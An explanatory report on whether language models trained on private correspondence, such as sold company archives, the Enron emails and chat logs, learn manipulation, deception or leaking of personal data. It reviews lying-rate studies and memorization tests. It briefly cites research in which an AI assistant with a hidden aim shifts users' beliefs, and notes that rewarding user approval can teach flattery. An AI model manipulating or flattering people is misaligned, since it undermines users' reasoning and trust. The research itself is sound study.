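# What language models learn about persuasion and manipulation from private correspondence

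## How private messages reach training data, and what the question asks

A language model is a program that learns to write by predicting, piece by piece, the text in a very large collection of examples. For most of the field's history, that collection was mostly public text: web pages, books, news and open forums. Developers now also want private correspondence, meaning messages written for a limited set of recipients, such as email, direct messages, workplace chat, sales email and customer-service logs. People use these messages to get what they want from one another, and they include confidential details. This raises the question of whether a model that learns from private correspondence picks up manipulation, deceptive framing or careless handling of private information at higher rates than a model that learns from public text.

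### The market in company archives

In 2026 defunct companies were selling their internal messages to AI developers. When the transcription firm cielo24 closed, its chief executive, Shanna Johnson, sold thirteen years of Slack chat, Jira tickets and email for "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to a Forbes report excerpted in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*. SimpleClosure, which helps startups wind down, brokered the sale. Most of its clients seem to get far less. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* reports nearly 100 deals over about a year, at $10,000 to $100,000 each, and Landymore's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI* puts the total recovered for founders at over $1 million. If both figures are right, the average deal was near the bottom of that range.

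By October the broker had handled more than 150 deals and expected to return over $10 million to startups by the end of the year, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). One founder, Keelan Miskell, netted roughly $25,000 for his code and was awaiting about $15,000 more for workspace data held in Google, Notion, Figma and Slack.

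Companies that are still operating also get offers. According to 科创板日报's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), Mercor, which supplies training data to AI labs, offered the startup Warmly up to $300,000 for its Slack chats, files and meeting transcripts, eight days after Warmly announced that a larger firm was buying it. Warmly's founder declined. The same Chinese business daily put the year's data deals at Protege, another data dealer, at $100 million or more, compared with about $30 million in the same period of 2025. Pitches reviewed by WIRED cited one-time fees of $350,000 to $1.8 million and more than $45 billion of spending by labs on private data, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026). The $45 billion figure may be inflated, since it comes from people trying to make a sale.

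The buyers want a record of how work gets done. 科创板日报 gives the example of an employee who cannot log in to a website: a ticket records the complaint, a Slack thread contains the engineers' argument about the cause, an email gives the fix, and a code change completes it. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, can learn from the whole sequence. These records also include persuasion, although no one is buying them for that.

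The largest known sale came out of the bankruptcy of Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. Google won the auction for the airline's data in August with a bid of $10 million, ahead of Mercor's $7.5 million. The size of the dataset is uncertain. Bomey (2026), in *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*, cites a court filing that lists about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams chats. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026), a blog essay, cites a November filing that lists about 1.9 billion emails and 664 million Teams items. Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*, still gave the lower numbers when the court approved the sale on 17 November. Duplicate copies in different mailboxes could explain the difference.

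Both sellers and buyers promise to remove identifiers. SimpleClosure's *For data asset buyers* says the firm removes personal data and credentials before it shares a dataset, and Google said a third party would scrub the Spirit archive before Google received it. The original terms still drew criticism. They let Google choose and pay the firm that did the scrubbing, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Spirit Airlines data*. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly*, objected that the terms covered consumers' privacy but didn't mention employees. A court-appointed ombudsman credited the two companies with "consequential steps" to protect consumers, according to Law360's *Spirit's Data Sale To Google Protects Consumers, Court Told*, but this did not resolve the complaint about employees. The flight attendants' union fought the sale until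 9 November, when it withdrew its opposition after Google agreed to leave out health data, drug and alcohol tests, disciplinary records and identity documents, to accept an independent assessor chosen together with the union, and not to try to re-identify anyone.

Those terms weaken the privacy objection but do not remove it. Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy describes workplace chat as "identifiable people", and Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a privacy startup, told Smalley that each copy, licence or breach of such a dataset gives someone a new chance to link the records up again. Protege's chief executive, Bobby Samuels, warned that badly anonymised material "could leak into model output". US law offers little protection because no federal statute bans such sales. European law is stricter, and *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin,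 2026) treats it as a limit on SpaceX's talks about buying defunct startups' customer records for its Grok model.

This scrubbing does not remove manipulation. If an email shames a colleague into working on Sunday, replacing the colleague's name with "Person 14" leaves the shaming intact. The Spirit agreement even required the scrubbing to preserve "referential integrity", meaning that linked records must stay linked. A model could therefore still learn who pressures whom and how the third reminder differs from the first. De-identification helps with the part of the question about handling private information, but is close to irrelevant to the part about manipulation.

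### Older and quieter routes

Private messages were in training data long before this market existed. In the early 2000s, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission released about 500,000 internal emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting fraud. In *Outlier and collapse*, Zimmer (2026) calls the corpus a canonical training dataset and connects it to present-day models. This report counts the emails as private correspondence, although anyone can now download them, because their senders wrote them for colleagues.

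EleutherAI, an open research collective, released an 825-gibibyte training set called the Pile at the end of 2020. It included the Enron emails because the other components contained almost no email. The emails take up 0.88 gibibytes and appear twice in each pass through the dataset, making up about 0.14 per cent of the text a model sees. Researchers were still able to extract Enron employees' addresses from trained models later. The corpus is limited as evidence about manipulation because it comes from one company, in one industry, with a scandal among its top executives.

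Conversations with AI assistants are a newer route into training data. Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025 so that it trains on chats where the user leaves the relevant setting on, and keeps those chats for up to five years. The change does not apply to its business services. OpenAI's terms at that time also allowed training on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out, and excluded business customers by default. These chats can include other people's private messages, because users paste in emails they have received and ask for help replying, without the senders having agreed to it.

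Customer-service logs mostly belong to the business that runs the service desk. A business can exclude its logs from its AI supplier's training and still fine-tune its own model on them or sell them. Both tickets and call transcripts appear in the pitches that WIRED saw. Platforms sometimes restrict access to messages. The Information reported that Salesforce, which owns Slack, blocked other software firms from searching or storing Slack messages, even when those firms' customers permit it. Slack archives are still bought and sold despite this restriction.

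The large developers do not publish enough detail about their training text to show how much of it is private correspondence, which archives went into which model, or at what stage. The stage matters because a model can learn different things from the same email depending on when and how the email is used in training. MIT Technology Review noted that no company has released tests comparing training on real workplace data with the alternatives.

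### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model processes a corpus of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss, the sum over all positions of −log *p*(next token | the tokens before it). The loss is low when the model gives high probability to what the writer wrote. For example, if writers who open an email with "I was surprised not to hear back from you" often go on to make the reader feel guilty, the model lowers its loss by assigning higher probability to guilt-inducing text. The procedure doesn't distinguish this pattern from harmless regularities in the text, such as the date in the email's header.

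Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The calculation is often the same as in pretraining, except that developers commonly count the loss only on the replies they want the model to give. With a customer-service log, the model learns to produce the agent's lines and uses the customer's lines as context. A few thousand examples can noticeably shift a model's style, so a modest archive has more effect in fine-tuning than it would in a corpus of trillions of tokens. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, point out that developers can easily fine-tune on datasets of human persuasion attempts.

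In reinforcement learning, the model has no example to copy. It produces an output, the output is scored, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the score is a closed sale or a changed opinion, the model may find tactics that no human in its training data used. Firms such as Surge AI use company archives to build "reinforcement-learning gyms", simulated workplaces in which agents practise tasks. Surge's Nick Heiner looks for variety and depth in the conversations. He says a rich Slack archive alone can be more valuable than a duller company's chat, email and calendars combined, Newsroom America reports. In a gym, the model reads the old messages in its inbox, but it is rewarded for completing the task, not for predicting what the messages contain. An archive used only in gyms therefore gives the model much less to imitate than the same archive in a pretraining corpus, and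 the design of the reward matters more than how the people who wrote the emails behaved.

Post-training covers all training after pretraining, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests and keeps a fairly steady tone. Developers use it to suppress unwanted habits, which may include habits learned from private text. It can also add new ones, since rewarding a model for pleasing users can teach it to flatter them, regardless of its pretraining data.

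### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Scholars define persuasion, manipulation and deception in different ways. Jones and Bergen treat deception as a kind of manipulation and manipulation as a kind of persuasion, which suits this question because the three so often occur together in private correspondence. Persuasion is any attempt to change a person's beliefs or behaviour through communication. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for example through false urgency or guilt. Deception is deliberately causing a false belief.

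A salesman who wants a small firm to buy invoicing software could write, "Your team told me it spends forty hours a month on invoices. Here are three customers of your size who halved that. Call any of them." If the facts are right, this is persuasion without manipulation. He could instead write, "I pushed my manager hard to get you this price, and I'll be in trouble if you go quiet now." Every word may be true, but this is still manipulation, because it works by making the buyer feel indebted and has no bearing on whether the software is any good. Or he could deceive the buyer and create false urgency by writing that only two licences remain at the current price, when the company can issue as many as it likes.

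Some cases are hard to classify as persuasion or manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It treats covertness, the degree to which the target is unaware of the influence, as one way to tell manipulation from persuasion. A buyer who sees through the guilt trip and gives in anyway would be a doubtful case by that test, though it fits the wider definition used here. Selective use of true facts is doubtful under any definition. The word "deliberately" also fits a salesman better than a model, because philosophers still disagree about whether models have intentions. Jones and Bergen avoid this problem by using the narrower notion of strategic deception, a tendency to mislead that varies with rewards or instructions. An experimenter can look for that tendency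 without settling what the model believes.

Researchers can measure manipulation by counting manipulative cues. A manipulative cue is an identifiable tactic in a message, such as an appeal to fear or a false promise, that human raters or another model can mark. Lies are harder to identify this way, because a rater who sees only "two licences remain" cannot know whether it is true. Counts of pressure or appeals to guilt are therefore more trustworthy than counts of lies, unless someone can check the claims against the facts.

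A model's propensity is how often it uses such cues under stated conditions. This is separate from its efficacy, which is how much its messages change what people believe or do. A model might make heavy, clumsy appeals to guilt and persuade nobody, while one that sticks to evidence might be very persuasive. The question about private correspondence mainly concerns propensity.

### The imitation hypothesis

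The simplest reason for concern is the imitation hypothesis, that a model learns to manipulate by imitating the manipulation in its training data. Carroll and colleagues observe that developers often train AI systems to imitate human data "which contains manipulative behaviors", and that models trained on internet text seem to learn both persuasion and manipulation from it. Applying the hypothesis to private correspondence requires the further premise that private messages contain more manipulation than public text does, or manipulation of a kind that models learn more easily.

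The mechanism is sound, since prediction rewards a model for reproducing whatever regularities the text has, but it is unclear how much of a finished assistant's behaviour it explains. Jones and Bergen list three reasons why a model might produce persuasive or deceptive text: examples in pretraining, direct reward during fine-tuning, and in-context learning, where the model responds to an instruction such as a request to persuade someone to donate. Carroll and colleagues expect, but do not claim to have found, that incentives in training, more than other factors, will account for a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice. If they are right, the reward influences what manipulation a model learns more than the corpus does.

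A further difficulty is that a pretrained model learns which text follows which context. From a million pushy sales emails, it may learn chiefly that sales emails are pushy and write pushy ones when asked, while its advice on a medical form stays the same. Public text already contains advertising, campaign speeches, fundraising appeals and manuals of sales technique, so a model trained on all of these has little left to learn about false urgency. Private messages could add examples of manipulation spread over many exchanges between people who know each other, which are harder to find on the open web.

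### What "higher rates" means

The claim becomes testable once it names a comparison. Take two models that are alike in size, base corpus, order of training and post-training. One also receives a quantity of private text and the other an equal quantity of matched public text. Give both the same prompts, and let *R* be the share of responses that contain at least one manipulative cue. Private text teaches manipulation at a higher rate if

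*R*(private) − *R*(public) > 0

by more than chance would produce. No published experiment makes this comparison directly, which is why the evidence has to come from its parts. The same design would serve for careless handling of private information, with disclosures in place of cues.

Private messages can be matched with public text in different ways. If the experimenter pairs private sales emails with public sales pages, topic and purpose are the same, so any difference comes from writing to one person instead of to everyone. If she pairs them with encyclopaedia articles, a difference will probably appear, but it may show only that sales writing is pushier than explanatory writing. A buyer of archives might care about the second comparison, but only the first can support the claim that privacy itself makes the difference.

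The difference depends on three quantities. Prevalence is the share of messages in a body of text that contain manipulation. Uptake is how much a model's behaviour changes for each manipulative example. Persistence is how much of that change survives post-training. As a rough approximation, a body of *N* messages raises the final cue rate by

*N* × prevalence × uptake × persistence.

The formula assumes that a model learns the same amount from every example, which is surely too simple. A model may learn nearly all it ever will about guilt from the first thousand guilt trips it sees.

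An example with invented numbers shows how the parts can cancel. If each model receives one million extra messages, and 6 per cent of the private messages and 2 per cent of the public ones are manipulative, the model given private messages receives 60,000 manipulative messages and the other receives 20,000. The table gives three cases, also invented, with uptake measured in percentage points of cue rate per 10,000 manipulative messages.

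| Invented case | Uptake, private / public | Rise after pretraining, private / public | Persistence | Final difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal uptake, everything persists | 0.5 / 0.5 | 3.0 / 1.0 points | 100% | 2.0 points |
| Public examples teach more | 0.5 / 1.5 | 3.0 / 3.0 points | 100% | 0 |
| Equal uptake, post-training removes nearly all | 0.5 / 0.5 | 3.0 / 1.0 points | 2% | 0.04 points |

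Prevalence is three times as high in the private text in every row, but only the top row yields a noticeable behavioural difference. In the middle row, the public examples are fewer but the model learns more from them, perhaps because published sales copy is more polished or closer to the test prompts. The difference in the bottom row is real but too small for an ordinary test to detect. With 10,000 responses from each model and a cue rate of about 5 per cent, the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.3 points, about eight times the effect. A study that counts manipulation in human messages therefore measures only one of the three factors, and a test of a finished assistant measures only their product.

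So far the comparison has been per token. The total effect on a real model also depends on volume, and there is far less private correspondence than public text. If, for illustration, a Spirit email averages 200 tokens and a Teams message 20, the lower counts give about 30 billion tokens. Meta reported a pretraining corpus of some 15 trillion tokens for its Llama 3 models in 2024, and the whole archive would be 0.2 per cent of a corpus that size. If a model learned three times as much about manipulation from each private token as from each public one, private text would still account for only about 0.6 per cent of what it learned on the subject. On the blog's count of 1.9 billion emails, the archive's share of the tokens would be nearer 2.6 per cent, so the disputed filing changes the estimated share by more than a factor of ten.

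A dataset that would be a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus can make up all of the data used in fine-tuning. For example, a company that adapts a model to its own service desk may use only its own logs in this last stage of training.

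## How much deception and manipulation people put in private and public messages

Judging the imitation hypothesis requires knowing whether private messages contain more manipulation than public text. Psychologists have counted lies in private communication since the 1990s, mostly by asking people to record their own. Hardly anyone has counted guilt trips, false urgency and other manipulation that doesn't require lying, so the evidence on prevalence is mainly about deception.

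### Lies by medium

The standard method for measuring how often people lie comes from *Lying in Everyday Life* (DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues, 1996). For a week, 77 students and 70 members of the public recorded every social interaction that lasted ten minutes or more, and every lie they told, defined as any intentional attempt to mislead someone. The students averaged 1.96 lies a day, or 0.31 per interaction, and the members of the public averaged 0.97 a day, or 0.20 per interaction. Fewer than 2 per cent of these interactions took place in writing, so the figures mostly describe spoken conversation.

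Most of the lies were mild. In about a quarter of them people pretended to feel more positive than they did, and fewer than 3 per cent were meant to hurt or annoy. The categories can be generous, though. The examples of lies told for someone else's advantage include one about the cost per square foot, told "to make money for the company", which a customer would probably classify differently.

*Deception and Design* (Hancock, Thom-Santelli and Ritchie, 2004) used the same kind of diary to compare lying across media. Over seven days, 28 students recorded 1,198 interactions and 310 lies, and rated from 1 to 9 how much they had planned each lie.

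| Medium | Lies recorded | Average lies per interaction | Average planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 66 | 37% | 3.3 |
| Face to face | 202 | 27% | 3.3 |
| Instant messages | 27 | 21% | 4.7 |
| Email | 9 | 14% | 6.3 |

Hancock and colleagues explain the order by whether a medium is live, whether it leaves a record, and whether it lets people talk at a distance. Most lies are unplanned, so live conversation gives people more chances to tell them. People are more wary of lying when there will be a record. Distance makes some lies easier, since a person on the phone can claim to be working while reading the news. Email allows distance but is slow and leaves a record. The lies people told by email were more planned, which may make them closer to manipulation than a hasty compliment is, but there were only nine of them.

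The 14 per cent figure for email is also probably too high. It is an average of each student's rate, so a student who wrote two emails and lied in one counts as 50 per cent. Dividing all the email lies by all the emails gives 6 per cent using the paper's printed total of 155 emails, or 9 per cent using the total of about 97 implied by its daily average. Even these figures are too high, because students recorded a truthful email only if it took at least ten minutes to write, but recorded every email that contained a lie.

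Markowitz (2021), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Deception and Design*, repeated the study with 250 people and six media. People again told the most lies per interaction by telephone and video chat, and the fewest by email, according to the University of Oregon's *Are people lying more with social media and smartphones?*. The differences between media were small, however, and differences between people explained more of the variation. If the pattern holds at work, the call transcripts that data brokers offer from a firm may contain somewhat more lies than that firm's email.

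### Lies per message

Diaries depend on people remembering what they said. Reynolds, Hancock and colleagues (2013), in *Everyday deception or prolific liars?*, partly avoided this problem by having people go through their saved text messages. *How often do you lie?* (Miller, 2023) describes a 2014 study by members of the same group, in which participants checked their 30 most recent texts. Twenty-three per cent found no lies, and the vast majority of the others reported lies in 10 per cent or less of their texts, or three at most.

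Dating messages have a similar rate of deception. Markowitz and Hancock examined over 3,000 messages that more than 200 dating app users had sent between matching with someone and meeting in person. The senders rated about 7 per cent of the messages as deceptive, according to Stanford News' *Stanford scholars examine the lies people tell on mobile dating apps* (2018). Roughly 30 per cent of the lies were "butler lies", which politely avoid or end a conversation. One person wrote that their phone was not working and later told the researchers, "My phone was fine. I just get too many stalkers."

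Lies can be a small share of private messages even where people gain from lying. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate alliances in private and then often betray one another. *It Takes Two to Lie* (Peskov et al., 2020) had players label each message as truthful or deceptive when they sent it, and had recipients mark whether they believed it. Senders labelled fewer than 5 per cent of the 17,289 messages as lies. The dataset is one of the best sources on deception in private text because senders labelled their own lies as they told them. Meta later used messages from other Diplomacy games to train Cicero, its Diplomacy-playing system.

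The low rate of lying in Diplomacy makes sense, since a betrayal only works on someone who trusts the betrayer, and trust takes many honest messages to build. A count of lies may therefore be a poor measure of manipulation. A player can send an ally twenty truthful messages just to make one lie believable, and all twenty would count as honest.

### A few people tell most of the lies

Averages hide large differences between people. When Serota and his colleagues (2010) surveyed 1,000 Americans, 59.9 per cent said they had told no lies in the previous 24 hours, and 5.3 per cent accounted for half of all the lies (Miller). In a later study, more than 630 people counted their lies for three months and recorded about 116,000. Three-quarters of the participants told between zero and two lies a day, while about 6 per cent averaged more than six (UAB News, 2021). Kashy and DePaulo (1996) found in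 *Who Lies?* that the people in the original diary samples who told more lies also had more manipulative personalities.

The prevalence of deception therefore varies a great deal among the archives someone might buy. The Slack history of a twenty-person startup may include one prolific liar or none, and if that person ran sales, the archive would contain far more deception than the average for workplace chat. An archive as large as Spirit's will be closer to an average, but only the average for one airline.

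Deception also varies with how close people are to the recipient. Holtgraves and Jenkins (2020), in *Texting and the Language of Everyday Deception*, collected real texts from 65 students and found that the deceptive ones involved people whom the students liked less and felt less close to. But Miller notes that in DePaulo's research, 53 per cent of the serious lies told by members of the public, and 72.7 per cent of those told by students, were to close partners. Business correspondence mostly goes to people who are not close, so if these findings carry over, it should contain more of the small lies and fewer of the serious ones.

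### Why the rates cannot be compared directly

The studies count different things. A diary study reports lies per interaction, a study of texts reports lies per message, and a survey reports the share of people who lied. To convert one rate into another, one has to know how the lies cluster. The dating study had about 15 messages per person. If every message had the same independent 7 per cent chance of being a lie, the share of people who lied at least once would be

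1 − 0.93^15 ≈ 66 per cent.

Nearly two-thirds of them reported no lies. If the rest sent as many messages as the others, they must have lied in about one message in five.

Message length also complicates comparisons with public text. The texts that Holtgraves and Jenkins collected averaged about nine words, so a hundred of them are roughly as long as one 900-word article. If dating messages are about as short, 900 words of them contain about seven lies. If every 900-word article on a website contained exactly one lie, 100 per cent of its articles would contain a lie, against 7 per cent of the messages, but the website would have only a seventh as many lies per word. The rate per word matters more for training, but none of these studies reports it.

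### The public side

Public text also contains deception, which researchers have usually measured without relying on the writers' own reports. Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, found that the review site Yelp had filtered out about 16 per cent of Boston restaurant reviews as suspicious. That is more than double the rate of deception in dating messages, but the Yelp figure is an algorithm's estimate, while the dating figure comes from people reporting their own lies.

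In *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, a survey of research on deceptive writing, Gröndahl and Asokan (2019) point out that the writer of a fake review may believe a hotel is excellent and still deceive readers by falsely implying that he has stayed there. They call this deception of authority. Internet trolls may likewise believe every word they post but hide their motive, so a fact-checker could miss both kinds of deception.

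False urgency is common in advertising and online shopping. Mathur and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, crawled about 11,000 shopping websites and found manipulative design on about 11 per cent of them, including countdown timers and low-stock warnings. They found outright deceptive practices on 183 sites. A false low-stock warning uses the same tactic in public as the salesman's email about the last two licences.

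The rates of propaganda and scams are harder to estimate. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino and colleagues, 2019) marked 18 techniques, such as appeals to fear, in 451 articles, but most of the articles came from outlets already known for propaganda. Published collections of scam letters contain only manipulation because the collectors were looking for it. Many of those letters were originally private emails, so a model can learn from a great deal of private manipulation without access to a private archive.

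Online dating allows a nearly matched comparison of public and private text, since the same sort of people write profiles for every user to see and messages for one. Markowitz told the Star Tribune that men overstate their height and women understate their weight. Toma, Hancock and Ellison (2008), in *Separating Fact from Fiction in Online Dating*, measured 80 daters and checked their ages, and found that 81 per cent had misstated their height, weight or age in their profile, mostly by small amounts. Only a little over a third of the people in the message study admitted any lie, so profiles look less honest than messages. But the comparison favours the messages, because checking the profiles also detected honest mistakes and lies that people would not admit to.

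These counts give little support to the idea that private text contains more deception than public text of the same kind. Researchers have not measured other forms of manipulation in both kinds of text by one method, so it is not known whether private text contains more of them. The invoicing salesman's guilt trip, for example, would not have appeared in any of the diaries unless it also contained a lie.

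### Why software cannot simply count the lies

Researchers can't compare private and public messages by running one lie detector over both, because no reliable detector exists. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, asked people to argue for a given statement and to report whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer did not believe the statement, whether or not the statement was true. Detectors that had done well on older datasets performed close to chance on these arguments. Large language models labelled most of the arguments truthful, and bigger models had the same bias.

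The verbal signs of lying also change from one dataset to the next. Gröndahl and Asokan found five studies in which deceivers used more first-person pronouns and four in which they used fewer, and concluded that deception leaves no stylistic trace that holds across subjects. Laboratory work had mostly suggested that liars avoid "I". Holtgraves and Jenkins collected real text messages and found the reverse of what they expected: first-person pronouns made up 10.6 per cent of the words in the deceptive messages people sent and 7.4 per cent in ordinary ones. The difference explained only about 2 per cent of the variation.

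People do little better at detecting deception. Other students who read these texts without context rated the truthful ones 7.1 out of 10 for truthfulness on average and the deceptive ones 6.6. One of the most deceptive messages had no obvious sign of deception in its wording, "That's totally fine:) sounds good!"

This limits what researchers can learn from the private collections they do have. Keila and Skillicorn (2005), in *Detecting Unusual and Deceptive Communication in Email*, ranked the Enron emails using word patterns from laboratory studies of lying, including a low use of first-person pronouns. The senders never labelled their own lies, so nobody can check how many of the top-ranked emails were deceptive, and the result from students' texts suggests that deceptive messages could even contain more first-person pronouns. Razi and colleagues (2022), in *Instagram Data Donation*, asked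 people aged 13 to 21 to donate their private conversations and flag the unsafe ones. Those labels come from people who took part in the conversations, but they cover harassment and sexual risk as well as manipulation, and volunteers decide what to donate.

Most datasets built to study manipulation contain no private messages. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) lists their sources. MentalManip, a widely used set with 13,000 annotations, consists of film dialogue. MultiManip uses 220 dialogues from reality television, LegalCon uses 1,063 court transcripts, and a language model wrote the conversations in ChatbotManip. In PersuasionForGood, real people try to persuade each other to donate real money, but they are crowdworkers doing a paid task.

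Film dialogue is a poor substitute for real private messages because a screenwriter usually wants the audience to notice the manipulation, while a manipulative colleague wants the reader to miss it. A detector trained on films will probably catch melodrama but miss a well-timed reminder of a past favour. Film scripts are also public text, so public sources alone already give a model many fictional examples of private manipulation.

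Even a tactic that a detector identifies correctly may have no effect on the reader. Shen and colleagues had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions with an AI assistant, which in some conditions had a hidden aim, and measured their beliefs before and after. They scored the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion. A rating of persuasiveness correlated weakly (0.14) with the size of the change in belief, and a flag for the use of any manipulative strategy had almost no correlation with it. Counting manipulative cues is therefore a poor way to measure how much a message changes beliefs, though it can still measure how often a writer tries to manipulate.

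### What private text has that public text often lacks

Even if private correspondence contains no more manipulation than public text, it may teach models manipulation differently. A private message has a known recipient, who usually has some history with the writer, and often a reply that shows whether a tactic worked. A sales page has none of these. Any claim about how this difference affects learning is an inference from how training works, since the studies of human messages did not train any models.

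A model trained on whole email threads learns to predict the replies as well as the messages, so it could learn which tactics work on whom. For example, it could learn that a second reminder tends to get an apology, or that a particular customer gives way when someone mentions his boss. It couldn't learn this from a collection of advertisements. But prediction alone only teaches the model to use each tactic about as often as people did, whether or not it worked.

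If a developer keeps only the successful threads, as a firm might when it trains a sales assistant on deals that closed, the model can learn to manipulate more often than the people who wrote the messages did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that salespeople send 1,000 reminders and use guilt in 100 of them. Thirty per cent of the guilt-inducing reminders get a reply, compared with 15 per cent of the other 900, which makes 30 replies to guilt and 135 to everything else. A model trained on all 1,000 reminders would use guilt about 10 per cent of the time, but one trained only on the 165 that got a reply would use it about 18 per cent of the time, even though the developer selected only for success.

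Some public text also contains such feedback. On Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, people post their opinions and mark the replies that changed their minds. But they are arguing with strangers in front of an audience, and they have asked to be persuaded. Private archives also have gaps, because a customer may answer an email by telephone or never explain why he bought.

For outright lies, the surrounding messages may matter more than the replies. "I'm so tired, have to be up early" reads the same whether or not it is true, so training on the lie has the same effect as training on an honest excuse. A company archive can contain other messages that reveal a lie. If a salesman emails a customer that two licences remain and then jokes to a colleague on Slack that the supply is unlimited, a model that reads both messages together can recognise the deception. If the messages are in separate training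 documents, they look like an ordinary sales email and an unrelated joke.

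## What models retain from private messages

Researchers can test whether a model has retained private information more easily than whether it has learned to manipulate. An email address is either right or wrong, so they can count how many addresses in a model's output match its training data. Research on private correspondence has therefore concentrated on memorization, a model's retention of specific training text, and mostly on addresses and phone numbers. This research doesn't cover whether an assistant keeps a secret that a user tells it during a task.

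### Three tests of memorization

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, distinguish three kinds of memorization by how much the tester has to supply. In verbatim memorization, a model can continue a passage from its training data. The researcher gives the model the text that came just before an address in the original document and checks whether the continuation contains the address. In associative memorization, a model can connect a person with an address outside the original passage. The researcher writes a new prompt with the person's name and sometimes a phone number. To test for cue-free memorization, which they call "extractable", the researcher asks for a list of addresses without naming anyone and checks whether any occur in the training data.

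The tests reflect different risks. Someone who can run the verbatim test already has the document up to the address, so they learn only a little more if it succeeds. The associative test requires only a name, so it is closer to what a stalker or fraudster would try. A cue-free leak could expose people nobody had asked about.

The Enron emails became standard material for these tests because they are real private messages that any researcher can check. Huang, Shao and Chang used them in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (2022). According to Luo and colleagues' summary, the paper found that models reproduce addresses when given the original context but are worse at supplying them when given a name. The paper also reports that naming conventions raised the success rate considerably. Researchers now disagree about how much of this success those conventions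 explain, since a model that has learned the pattern firstname.lastname@company can write a correct address it has never read.

### Memory or guesswork

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) report high rates of verbatim memorization in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*. They searched the Pile for email addresses, IP addresses and US phone numbers, checked a sample of the results by hand and kept 483 genuine ones. They then prompted models from Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, with up to 80 tokens of the text before each identifier. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6 per cent of the identifiers exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7 per cent.

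The largest model's rate was nearly 20 per cent for email addresses and under 5 per cent for phone numbers. The percentages imply 42 addresses out of 214, so the true rate for similar addresses could be from about 14 to 25 per cent, given sampling error. Subramani and colleagues conclude that developers should filter and anonymise their training data aggressively.

Luo and colleagues argue that most such hits are guesses from cues in the prompt. They measure the cues with an overlap score,

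c(s, p) = LCS(ν(s), ν(p)) / |ν(s)|,

where *s* is the address and *p* is the prompt. The function ν removes capitals and punctuation, LCS is the length of the longest unbroken run of characters that the two share, and |ν(s)| is the length of the address. A score of 1 means that the prompt already contains the whole answer. For an email address, they score the part before the @ and the domain separately, leave out endings such as ".com", and average the two scores in proportion to length.

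Suppose that the prompt is "name: Nora Velling, email:", which ν turns into "namenoravellingemail". The table scores three invented addresses against it.

| Invented address | Characters shared before the @ | Characters shared in the domain | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| nora.velling@gmail.com | 11 of 11 | 4 of 5 | 15/16 = 0.94 |
| nora.velling@quillmere.com | 11 of 11 | 2 of 9 | 13/20 = 0.65 |
| nv7731@quillmere.com | 1 of 6 | 2 of 9 | 3/15 = 0.20 |

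A model could produce the first address just by knowing that many people use their full name at Gmail, and the word "email" in the prompt contains most of the letters in "gmail". Nobody could work out the third address from the name, so a model that produced it would almost certainly have retained it. Luo and colleagues therefore count hits only among examples whose overlap falls below a chosen threshold.

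They applied this to multilingual models trained on mC4, a corpus of public web pages, in 32 languages. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08 per cent of email addresses verbatim. The average overlap was 0.90 for the hits and 0.50 for the misses, and the hit rate was close to zero among examples with an overlap below 0.5. For many of the correct phone numbers, the prompt contained a fax number that differed by only one or two digits. Given a name, the model supplied the right address less than once in a thousand attempts, and most of the correct addresses were Gmail addresses. When the researchers asked it just to list addresses, the output contained 140 that occurred in the training data, and generic ones such as those beginning with "info@" were common.

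Their most persuasive evidence comes from addresses the models had never seen. They collected 16,826 examples from outside the training data and ran the same tests. The hit rate rose with overlap along almost the same curve for seen and unseen addresses, whereas memorization should have made the curve for seen addresses higher. With a hit rate of about 1 per cent and this many examples, the comparison could miss a memorization effect of a fifth of a percentage point. A few hits had little or no overlap with the prompt, including one Belarusian address that scored zero, and these are the most likely to have been memorized.

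Luo and colleagues then repeated the tests on the Enron emails with GPT-J-6B, an open model trained on the Pile. It completed 333 addresses verbatim, or 0.95 per cent. Given names alone, it produced 28 correct addresses across four wordings of the prompt, or 0.21 per cent, and about half were at general providers such as Hotmail. The evidence for the cue explanation is weaker here than for the web pages. The gap in average overlap between verbatim hits (0.77) and misses (0.55) was much narrower, and the comparison with unseen addresses used the multilingual models, not GPT-J.

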